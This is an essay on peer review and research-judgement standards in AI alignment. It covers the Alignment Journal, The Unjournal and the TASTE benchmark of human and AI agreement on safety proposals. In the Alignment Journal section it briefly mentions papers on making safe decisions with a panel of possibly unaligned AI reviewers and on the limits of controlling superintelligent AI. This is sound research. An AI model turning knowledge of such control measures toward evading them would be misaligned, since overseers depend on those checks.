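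Another participant disputed the claim that reviewers must reason better than authors, arguing that they only need to make different mistakes. Suppose an author has overlooked ten errors. A mediocre reviewer who notices three errors in ten, regardless of which kinds the author tends to miss, will find about three of them. A reviewer who catches nine in ten in most papers will find none if they miss the same errors as this author. This is Kraemer's argument about correlated errors, and it is a reason to choose reviewers from other schools. The doubtful researcher accepted the point but still predicted that reviewers would not catch much. One reason to agree is that a specialist in the theory of agents may not know enough about experiments on neural networks to criticise one in detail.

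The effort required is another obstacle. The same researcher already gave authors private feedback and estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, since it would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. The field may therefore have more careful review than outsiders can see. But private feedback doesn't help other readers, and authors choose who gives it. They have little reason to choose critics who think differently, since such criticism is unpleasant to receive and takes effort to use.

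A participant in the discussion proposed a dedicated journal that would pay for thorough reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week, and return first reviews within two weeks. Others replied that people had suggested journals before but had been too busy to start one.

### Rigour and the shape of the work

Some critics within the field argue that forums lack machine learning's standards of rigour, and that trends, personality and celebrity therefore decide which research people value. They predict that writers will respond by announcing new research directions, coining terms, and using mathematics that impresses readers but supports no useful claim. Academic critics add that commenters seldom specialise in the topic, cannot require changes before publication, and may go easy on people whose goodwill they need.

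Defenders of forums answer that conferences reward the wrong kind of work. A paper that improves a benchmark score fits what reviewers expect, but an argument about future systems often does not. The founders of the Alignment Journal think machine learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term understanding. They also describe the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated.

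The reasons researchers give for avoiding conferences do not all support this defence. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the three he heard most often from AI safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these is a complaint about conference standards, and the first is close to what critics mean by insularity.

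Some evidence supports both complaints. Researchers in natural language processing, a neighbouring field, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods, which a reviewer from that field would probably notice. The Nobel laureate experiment by Huber and colleagues shows that reputation can sway formal reviewers too, but a conference can hide the author's name, which a forum normally shows. As for the other complaint, papers about "understanding" a topic do fit badly with benchmarks, which is why Wen and colleagues left them out.

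The two criticisms could both be true. If forums reward personality and conferences reward benchmark results, a careful theoretical paper by an unknown author could do badly at both. Measuring either effect would require sending the same alignment papers to conference reviewers and to forum readers who cannot see the authors' names or the current score.

### Lessons from the ILIAD proceedings

The founders of the Alignment Journal had a practice run with the proceedings of a 2024 conference in Berkeley. ILIAD, an organisation for mathematical alignment research, held the conference for about 120 people and published nine of its workshop papers. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), who describe the experience in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, wanted to bring academics and alignment researchers together. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while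 some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, incremental and unwilling to face hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of submissions, but the process took more than eight months, and they thought it should take two at most. They had assigned each author two papers at random to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Keeping a consistent standard was also harder than they had expected. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but the problem appeared with only nine published papers from one fairly specialised conference. Random assignment may explain part of it, since a reviewer who cannot follow a proof has to judge the paper by something else.

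For the second conference, in 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a summary of the review discussion. They estimated the cost at about $850 a paper, but had not yet paid anyone when they described the scheme. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The Alignment Journal's founders therefore considered making payment depend on the whole exchange, though they could not tell how much the conference deadline had sped up the first reports.

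### The Alignment Journal

In their first announcement, in 2026, the founders proposed to judge papers on two questions: whether the work is sound, and whether it deepens understanding. The Alignment Journal now has three criteria:

- **Correctness:** readers should have good reason to believe the claims, and the authors must give serious caveats enough prominence.
- **Insight:** the paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a better benchmark score does not do by itself.
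- **Value:** for at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now.

The last criterion suits a divided field because a paper does not have to matter to everyone. Work from a small school can qualify even if the larger schools have no use for it. But an editor still has to decide whether it is enough that the small school's readers would value the paper, or whether they must also have good reason to.

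The editors set a narrower standard through the journal's scope. A submission must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Examples are a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors decline benchmark papers without review, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would decline the invented paper about the "I don't know" pattern at this stage. In effect, the editors have sided with Cole on what counts as a result before reviewers can debate the question.

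This should make the remaining reviewers more consistent. It also makes the source of the standard clear, since anyone can read the scope and disagree with it. The drawback is that different founders could have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and reviews of the accepted papers would not show whether it was badly drawn.

A reader tested that boundary early by asking whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, answered that a new journal takes a risk if it publishes work judged by less objective criteria, because even a slight appearance of softness could hurt it. He thought separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help but would be hard to get right at the start. He also wrote that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters, and he invited supporters of philosophy to compile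 a list of model papers. Such a list would serve the same purpose as Kuhn's model achievements. The journal's published scope now covers moral philosophy, including metaethics, and the philosopher Seth Lazar sits on the senior editorial board.

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. Under one possible schedule from its early plans, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review. Each week ahead of a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing the summary would add $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, given their estimate that a typical research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

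Volunteer reviewers are often short of time and late. Payment can solve both problems, but it cannot supply the missing standard of quality. The bonus for excellent reviews creates a further need for one, because somebody has to decide which reviews are excellent. An editor from one school of thought may find its members' reviews more perceptive and pay them more. The founders list favouritism by editors among the risks and are prepared to change or drop the scheme.

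Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. Reviewers of a rejected paper remain anonymous, so a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected risks less than one who approves a bad paper. The founders acknowledge this weakness.

Each accepted paper also comes with a summary by a reviewer, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract. The founders object that ordinary review reduces hours of expert reading to a decision to accept or reject. Reviewers at the 2025 conference were instructed to write 150 to 500 words on a paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, without giving an overall verdict. Daniel Herrmann, for example, reviewed a paper on a theory of rational choice called updateless decision theory. He explained the paper's two contributions, warned that its theorems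 rely on strong assumptions, and pointed out that its framework suits some rival theories less well. He added that decision theories are hard to evaluate because many ways of evaluating them assume answers to the questions in dispute.

A summary like this lets readers with different standards use the same review. Someone looking for new mathematics learns that the proofs may disappoint, and someone looking for clear concepts learns that the paper may be worth the effort. The summary does not help an editor decide whether to publish. Authors who cannot accept the wording can withdraw their paper, which may push reviewers towards milder criticism, although there was very little conflict of this kind at the 2025 conference.

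MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone. The journal then listed four papers under review and none published, and its editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted. Three of the four papers develop mathematical results. One proves conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can make safe decisions even if no member is aligned. The fourth paper surveys the limitations of more than twenty ways to control superintelligent AI, so the editors evidently do not refuse all surveys. Decisions on such different papers will be the first real test of whether the criteria lead to consistent judgements.

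Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper. This should find interested, competent people, but it will also attract an author's allies and rivals. Editors make the final choice, with some help from AI tools that search for experts outside the usual networks. The founders have less faith in automated checks designed for other fields because, according to the Alignment Journal, alignment has few settled conventions on method for software to enforce.

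### Consciousness science and tests agreed by rivals

Consciousness science has ordinary journals and laboratories, but its schools disagree about what a theory of consciousness must explain. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features it attributes to every experience and identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts form a causally unified whole. It implies that some very simple systems are slightly conscious and that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Its rival, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that people become conscious of something when a network including the front of the brain broadcasts it widely.

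In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Journalists had recently covered an experiment that compared the theory with another, and the signatories thought the coverage made integrated information theory look better tested than it was. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core, and that nobody could test the core itself.

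The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the theory has many problems but that the label was out of proportion and would damage the whole field. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who favours a different approach, argued that a theory can be scientific if it leads to testable predictions, even if its central claims cannot be tested directly. In 2025, about 100 researchers defended the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* with *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* Tononi and colleagues answered in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, which describes the dispute as a clash of two paradigms.

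Both sides had good points. Strange conclusions do not make a theory unscientific, but a successful prediction gives little support to a theory that does not clearly imply it. The number of signatures shows how widespread an opinion was but adds no further argument. Calling a theory pseudoscience goes further than giving it a low score, because editors who accepted the label would have no reason to send papers based on the theory to reviewers.

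The experiment behind the news coverage handled rival schools in another way, through adversarial collaboration. Supporters of both theories and researchers from neither camp together designed experiments for which the theories predicted different outcomes, and they published the predictions before they had the results. This was a sensible precaution because Yaron and colleagues had examined 412 consciousness experiments in 2022 and found that they could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone.

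The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. It had shown 256 people images such as faces and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while measuring their brain activity in three ways. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

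Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the image, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation. The front of the brain carried some information about the images, but the second burst was mostly missing. Each theory therefore failed a test that its own supporters had accepted in advance, which rarely happens in ordinary review, but neither camp gave up its theory.

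A failed prediction should count more heavily against a theory the more firmly the theory implies it. Suppose a result is 90 per cent likely if a theory is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. If the result does not appear, the odds on the theory fall to a quarter of what they were (0.10 / 0.40). If the figures are 60 and 50 per cent, the odds fall only to four fifths (0.40 / 0.50). Rivals can agree on what to measure and still disagree about which case applies, and much of the argument over the open letter was about this.

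AI safety researchers could use the method where schools of thought expect different results from current models. It would not help where the schools value different things, as with the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish.

### The Unjournal's public ratings

Global priorities research draws on economics, philosophy and forecasting, so researchers can borrow standards for many of its methods. They have more trouble judging which findings matter most for decisions. The Unjournal, which evaluates research without running a conventional journal, commissions reviews in the empirical part of this area. Its subjects include global health, animal welfare, AI governance and catastrophic risks, according to The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*. Its staff considered adding more technical AI safety research but did not want to duplicate the Alignment Journal's work (The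 Unjournal, *Team Discussion*, 2026).

The Unjournal pays expert evaluators and publishes what they write, even when it is highly critical. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes how evaluators score a paper on overall quality and separately on criteria such as strength of evidence, rigour of methods, clarity, openness and relevance to global priorities. They also state how uncertain they are about each score. Since The Unjournal does not accept or reject papers, it does not have to turn these scores into a single decision. A funder who cares mainly about evidence and a charity that cares mainly about relevance can weigh the scores differently.

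Disagreements are easier to interpret when evaluators state their uncertainty. Suppose two evaluators each give a range of 10 points on either side of their score and are 90 per cent sure that the range contains the paper's true quality. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, their scores should differ by more than about 14 points in only one case out of ten. If larger gaps are common, the evaluators are overconfident or are not rating the same thing. Without stated ranges, a reader who sees scores of 60 and 80 can't tell whether the reviewers would find the gap surprising.

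Little evidence exists so far on how closely The Unjournal's evaluators agree. The Alignment Journal cites preliminary results from 33 to 45 paired evaluations by people and AI models. The strongest models' overall ratings correlated with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings did with each other. People could therefore agree closely with both the models and each other, or poorly with both, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If 40 papers gave a correlation of 0.4, the true value could lie between about 0.10 and 0.63. The Unjournal also selects papers that it expects to be influential, many from prestigious working paper series. The resulting narrow range of quality could lower the correlation, as it probably did in the study by Pier and colleagues.

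Evaluators also predict the prestige of the journal that will publish the paper. Reinstein and colleagues can check these predictions against where the paper is published, although they acknowledge that journal placement is not the paper's true quality. Placement has the same weakness as conference awards, because other reviewers decide it. An evaluator who knows which topics economics journals tend to publish could predict well without being a good judge of research.

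When The Unjournal's staff and readers help choose which papers to evaluate, they can hide the existing scores until they have given their own. Other fields could easily copy this small precaution. LessWrong voters who see a post's karma before voting may find it harder to form an independent opinion.

### One paper under six arrangements

These arrangements replace a shared standard with different things, and the invented paper about the "I don't know" pattern would fare differently under each:

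| Arrangement | In place of a shared standard | Likely result for the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference | The opinions of the available reviewers | Depends on who gets it |
| Forum and yearly review | Readers' votes, at once and after a year | A score within days, and perhaps Cole's objection as a comment |
| Funder or mentor | The applicant's record, references and fit with the funder's aims | A decision before the experiment takes place |
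| Alignment Journal | A scope set by the editors, and a description for readers | Rejection without review, unless the authors add a formal claim |
| Adversarial collaboration | Tests that the rivals accept in advance | A new experiment, if Ito and Cole can agree on what a mechanism should predict |
| The Unjournal's method | Separate public ratings with stated uncertainty | Both opinions in print, with no decision |

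Adversarial collaboration is the only method that produces new evidence about the disagreement, but it is by far the slowest and most expensive. The Unjournal's method preserves the disagreement and leaves readers to resolve it, which a funder with a fixed budget cannot do. Conferences, funders and the Alignment Journal must reach a decision, so somebody's idea of good work has to prevail. The Alignment Journal states its idea most openly, but its plan to have one reviewer write the summary could hide a dispute among the reviewers of an accepted paper. When the reviewers come from different schools of thought, a second summary would let readers see both sides and would cost about $300 more under the proposed payments.

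## Tests of judgement among AI safety researchers and AI models

The best figures on how closely AI safety researchers agree come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project to test whether AI models can tell good proposals for safety research from weak ones. Because there is no answer key, Baig and colleagues first collected experienced researchers' opinions and measured how closely those opinions matched.

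### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote 135 proposals of about 280 words, three for each of 45 research questions. It had derived most of the questions from real proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic, the AI company where two of the three authors work. The model drafted 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of selection reduced these to three. The selected proposals probably vary less in quality than the proposals a funder receives.

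Model-written proposals can pass for human ones, at least with busy readers. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier system in a real selection round for the fellowship without saying so, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal. The four researchers then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal. Afterwards, each researcher revised their own scores and did not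 have to agree with their partner.

Two people who talk can agree simply by compromising. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. They left out ties, so coin tosses would agree 50 per cent of the time. These are the results for proposals that answered the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

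| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The researchers' first preferences matched those of the other pair 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which fell to 49 per cent, a change well within the range of chance. Only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion did clearly better than chance.

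The 68 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. If the true rate were 53 per cent in all six groups, a given group of 58 comparisons would reach 68 per cent only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, but the highest of the six would reach it about 10 per cent of the time. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with the other pair was 59 per cent at first and 62 per cent for the strong judgements after discussion. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong judgements at the end, which is somewhat reassuring, but the other six had only two to eight comparisons each.

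Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion does more than averaging two researchers' scores. They averaged each strongly confident researcher's first scores with the partner's first scores, and the averages agreed with the other pair 57 per cent of the time. They take the 11-point gap between this and 68 per cent as a sign that discussion adds information. They may be right, but with 44 comparisons on one side and 58 on the other, the gap could easily be due to chance.

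The table also fits another explanation, which is that researchers may have mostly learned from the discussions which of their opinions to trust. Strong judgements did about 7 points better than the rest before the discussions and about 24 points better afterwards, although overall agreement had not improved. If this explanation is right, an editor should ask reviewers how confident they are after they have talked to each other, as well as when they submit their reviews.

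### From 68 to 77 per cent

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals, which could answer different questions. They kept only pairs in which the same researcher had judged both proposals with strong confidence after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals.

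Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. In those cases, Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which score was higher. By this method, other researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. This figure covers 85 pairs and excludes seven that produced only ties. Agreement was 83 per cent for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

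The filter uses only the first researcher's confidence and scores, so the others could still have disagreed, but they mostly agreed. AI safety researchers evidently share some idea of what a good proposal is. But the 77 per cent applies to cases that at least one person found clear. The 135 proposals can form 9,045 pairs, and the benchmark contains 92 of them. If Ito gives one proposal a 5 and another a 2 and is sure about both, Brandt will probably also prefer the first. A funder's hard choices are between proposals that Ito scores 3, and for those the 53 per cent is a better guide.

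The figure also depends on a few people and on some arbitrary choices. One researcher provided the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, three researchers including that one provided 79, and four of the ten researchers provided none. When Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten, agreement ranged from 70 to 82 per cent. Agreement was about 70 per cent in the 52 pairs left after they removed the four most common proposals.

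They left out the ratings they had collected on 24 further questions. Their main reason for thinking these ratings worse is that agreement was much lower, though the procedure had also differed slightly and only four of the researchers had taken part. Excluding questions with low agreement is defensible in a benchmark of clear cases, but it could mislead anyone who wants to learn how divided a field is, because questions that really divide researchers will look like bad data.

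### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, so they could look for the causes of disagreement as well as its amount. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarised the transcripts, derived a list of causes and assigned each of 129 disagreements to one main cause. The third column sorts them by the sources of disagreement in the example of Ito, Brandt and Cole:

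| Main cause | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Mistake |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Mistake |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Unclear writing |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Unclear task |
| They held different empirical beliefs, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Empirical belief |
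| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Standards |
| Other | 19% | Unsorted |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from mistakes, almost as many from different expectations about the facts, and only about a fifth from the weight that researchers gave to different criteria. In one disagreement over criteria, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while the partner thought it lacked novelty. After they discussed it, the first researcher moved towards a tie, but the partner still preferred a different proposal. Each understood the other's reason, and neither could point to an error by the other.

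A fifth seems low for a field that its own members call pre-paradigmatic, but the study's design helps to explain it. All ten researchers do empirical work and came through two organisations, the MATS programme and the Constellation research centre. The proposals were all empirical too, and everyone was asked to judge them as mentors for one fellowship whose purpose is to make advanced AI go well. Disputes between the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish would therefore rarely have come up. The list also has no category for an objection like Cole's, that a piece of work does not count as a result. A panel that included a theorist of idealised agents and a specialist in present-day social harms might have produced a very different table.

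Beliefs and standards also overlap, but the model assigned each disagreement one main cause, so it had to classify mixed cases as one or the other. With 129 cases, the order of the three most common named causes could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match researchers to narrower areas of expertise, which should reduce the share of disagreements that come from not knowing earlier work. Less welcome is that it would probably also raise agreement because specialists in one narrow area tend to share expectations about which techniques will succeed. Kraemer's warning about correlated errors applies here.

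### Whether discussion finds quality or only agreement

If a quarter of the disagreements came from mistakes, discussion should have corrected many of them, and people who have read a proposal correctly should agree better with outsiders. Overall, discussion did not improve agreement with outsiders, though the sample is too small to rule out a gain of a few points. Researchers may also have corrected some of each other's mistakes and picked up others, since a confident partner can pass on a wrong forecast as easily as a right one.

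Evidence from conferences shows more clearly that reviewers move towards each other. The scores in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggested this. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) studied reviews from a large conference on language processing and found that authors' replies made only a marginal difference to a reviewer's final score, which depended largely on the reviewer's first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. The paper discusses this as a conformity bias.

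Moving towards one's colleagues can be rational, because a reviewer whose own reading has a reliability of 0.34 has good reason to take two other readings into account. It would be worrying if reviewers instead followed whoever spoke first or most forcefully. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of speaking first at another machine learning conference, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They randomly varied which reviewer they asked to open the discussion, and found no evidence that the opener's opinion swayed the outcome.

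None of these studies can show whether the revised opinions were better, because none has an independent measure of quality. The pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used could provide one, though their experts judged the pairs without discussion. If other experts predicted more of the benchmark results after discussing such pairs, discussion would have improved their judgement and not just their agreement, at least for questions with a measurable answer.

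### Reviewers at 46 conferences

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for the figure of 53 per cent, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science. For pairs of papers at the same conference, excluding ties, a second reviewer's scores put the two papers in the same order as a first reviewer's scores 61.0 per cent of the time.

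Older studies of journals would predict almost exactly this result. If scores are roughly normally distributed and two reviewers' scores correlate at ρ, the reviewers will put two papers in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The formula gives 61 per cent for ρ = 0.34, the average reliability that Bornmann and colleagues found. The 53 per cent among AI safety researchers corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.09.

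It would be too quick to conclude that AI safety researchers agree less than other reviewers, since the designs differ in several ways:

| | TASTE, first preferences | TASTE, benchmark | 46 conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 53% | 77% | 61% |
| Work judged | Short proposals by one AI model | The same, clearest pairs only | Full submissions |
| Scores compared | One person's scores for both proposals | Often a different person for each proposal | Usually a different person for each paper |
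| Discussion between the people compared | None | None | Possible |

Two of these differences probably raise the conference figure. Submissions to a conference range from excellent to hopeless, while the 135 proposals had all passed the same selection, and nearly three quarters of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3. Conference reviewers may also have discussed a paper with each other before their scores became final. Another difference lowers the figure. The first and second "reviewer" of a paper are positions on a list, filled by different people for different papers, so a harsh reviewer on one paper and a lenient one on the next can reverse an order that no single person would have reversed. Bao and colleagues therefore regard 61 per cent as a minimum.

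The similarity of the three answers to each question does not seem to explain the low TASTE figure. When Baig and colleagues compared first scores for proposals on different questions, agreement was between 49 and 54 per cent at every level of confidence. In a separate exercise without discussion, researchers compared proposals by people with proposals by the model, and agreement was again around 50 per cent. However, six minutes per proposal is far less time than most conference reviewers spend on a paper. A fair comparison would give AI safety researchers full papers, a few hours for each and the form a conference uses.

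### AI models as judges

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Each model read the instructions that the researchers had received and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Fable 5 did best, with 60 per cent correct, and the lowest score was 41 per cent.

Even Fable 5's score of 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60 per cent on average, or a little less because each score combines two versions of the test. The 19 models averaged about 52 per cent. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it spent more effort on reasoning, and by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time.

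Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they got only 51 and 48 per cent of the pairs right. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50 per cent, which may be due to chance with so few pairs. If any of these low scores is not due to chance, that model reliably picks the proposal researchers like less. It must therefore be detecting something they care about, and reversing its answers would make it a useful judge.

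Baig and colleagues found signs that models recognise the same qualities as researchers but weigh them differently. They asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' answers on novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with most of the models' own preferences. The models' choices instead followed their answers on importance, which hardly matched the researchers' preferences. In the example with Ito and Brandt, a difference in weights did not make either of them a bad judge. A low score on TASTE shows that a model is a poor substitute for these researchers, not that its judgement is poor.

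But some of the models' errors are clear faults. For some models, swapping the order of the two proposals changed the stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31 per cent of the time when given the question and 47 per cent without it. On pairs from different questions, it was right 69 per cent of the time when given the questions, so correcting this fault might close a good part of the gap.

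The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers reached 77 per cent after talking to a colleague and revising their scores, while each model worked alone. On the 52 pairs without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 per cent and the researchers about 70, but with so few pairs the true difference could be zero.

AI models struggle to match experts' judgements of research ideas in other fields, as they do with safety research proposals. Bao and colleagues asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate hypotheses that AI models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings on novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's ratings had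 a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, and most of the judges' ratings fell slightly above the middle of the scale.

Bao and colleagues call this weak agreement, but 0.35 is about the level that two journal reviewers reach. Only the author of each paper rated its hypotheses, so the study cannot show how well a second scientist would have matched the first. Their pessimism has better support from a stricter test, in which the judges had to order two hypotheses rated by the same scientist. A reasoning model with web search was right 41 per cent of the time on feasibility, 43 per cent on novelty and 55 per cent on probability. The correlations may therefore have come mostly from differences between papers or scientists, while the judges were nearly useless for choosing between two ideas about the same problem.

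### Models trained to match reviewers

One remedy is to train a model on experts' ratings, as Bao and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. On new pairs of hypotheses in biology, the trained model agreed with the scientist 69 per cent of the time on novelty, 62 per cent on feasibility and 67 per cent on probability. They point out that these rates exceed the 61.0 per cent consistency of conference reviewers.

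The two numbers describe different tasks. In one, a single scientist compared short hypotheses, and in the other, several reviewers scored whole papers. Even on the same task, a model could agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge of quality. Suppose that in every pair of papers, 73 per cent of reviewers prefer one paper and 27 per cent prefer the other. Two reviewers picked at random will agree 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 per cent, of the time. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will match a random reviewer 73 per cent of the time, even if the majority is wrong about which paper is better.

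The mathematics of the training makes this concrete. Bao and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a score and treats the probability that a reviewer prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. Suppose Ito's school makes up 60 per cent of the reviewers and prefers paper A for its originality, while Brandt's school makes up 40 per cent and prefers B for its rigour. The scores that fit best have a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The size of the difference still records that reviewers were divided. But an editor who ranks papers by score will put A first every time, so a division of 60 to 40 becomes a rule. If the editor had collected ratings from a pool with the opposite balance, the trained model would rank B first, although neither paper had changed.

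A model trained on many reviewers' ratings will tend to average out individual mistakes, such as one reviewer misreading a proposal, so it may be steadier than any single reviewer. But it cannot average out tendencies that most reviewers share. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, and were more willing to adopt them. They may have been right about the probability, because their own ideas had usually already been through a study. A model trained on those ratings cannot separate this good reason from a liking for the familiar, and will learn both.

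When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59 to 66 per cent, while Opus 5's fell from 51 to 41 per cent. The models' explanations often rested on simple rules about which techniques a given researcher seemed to like. A model can use such rules to predict a person's score without assessing the proposal.

Bao and colleagues do not want developers to use training to eliminate the remaining disagreement. They argue that a research community keeps revising its idea of what counts as novel or plausible, and that a model can learn the community's present taste much more easily than the practice by which that taste changes. This matters most in a young field. If AI safety venues had adopted a judge trained on reviews from a few years ago, it would have favoured the topics and methods reviewers liked then, and authors would have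 had a reason to keep supplying them.

### Judging research that cannot be checked

AI models do far better when an experiment decides who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed a series of experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. *TasteVal* measured how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's result using less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

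Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, so some of the contrast with TASTE may come from progress between models, but most of it probably comes from the difference in tasks. Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but deliberately fixes the problem, so the choice of problem is not tested. The researchers in TASTE had to judge whether a project was worth doing, and no score exists for that. The language model that Wen and colleagues trained, by contrast, had measured outcomes to learn from.

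Much of AI safety research offers no such outcomes. Baig and colleagues give forecasts of the risks from future AI systems as an example, and cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) for the general point that progress on many safety questions has no crisp measure. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of expert ratings to arguments whose truth nobody can look up. Such ratings make it possible to test a model on philosophical work, which benchmarks with measured outcomes leave out. The result also depends on which experts give the ratings, because two experts who accept different premises can give the same argument very different marks, and a model that matches one of them will then not match the other.

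Developers of such tests could partly address this by recruiting raters from several schools and reporting a model's agreement with each separately. A model that matched empirical researchers 75 per cent of the time and theorists 45 per cent would average 60 per cent, the same as Fable 5 on TASTE. Reporting only the average would make it look like a mediocre judge and hide that it had adopted one side's standards.
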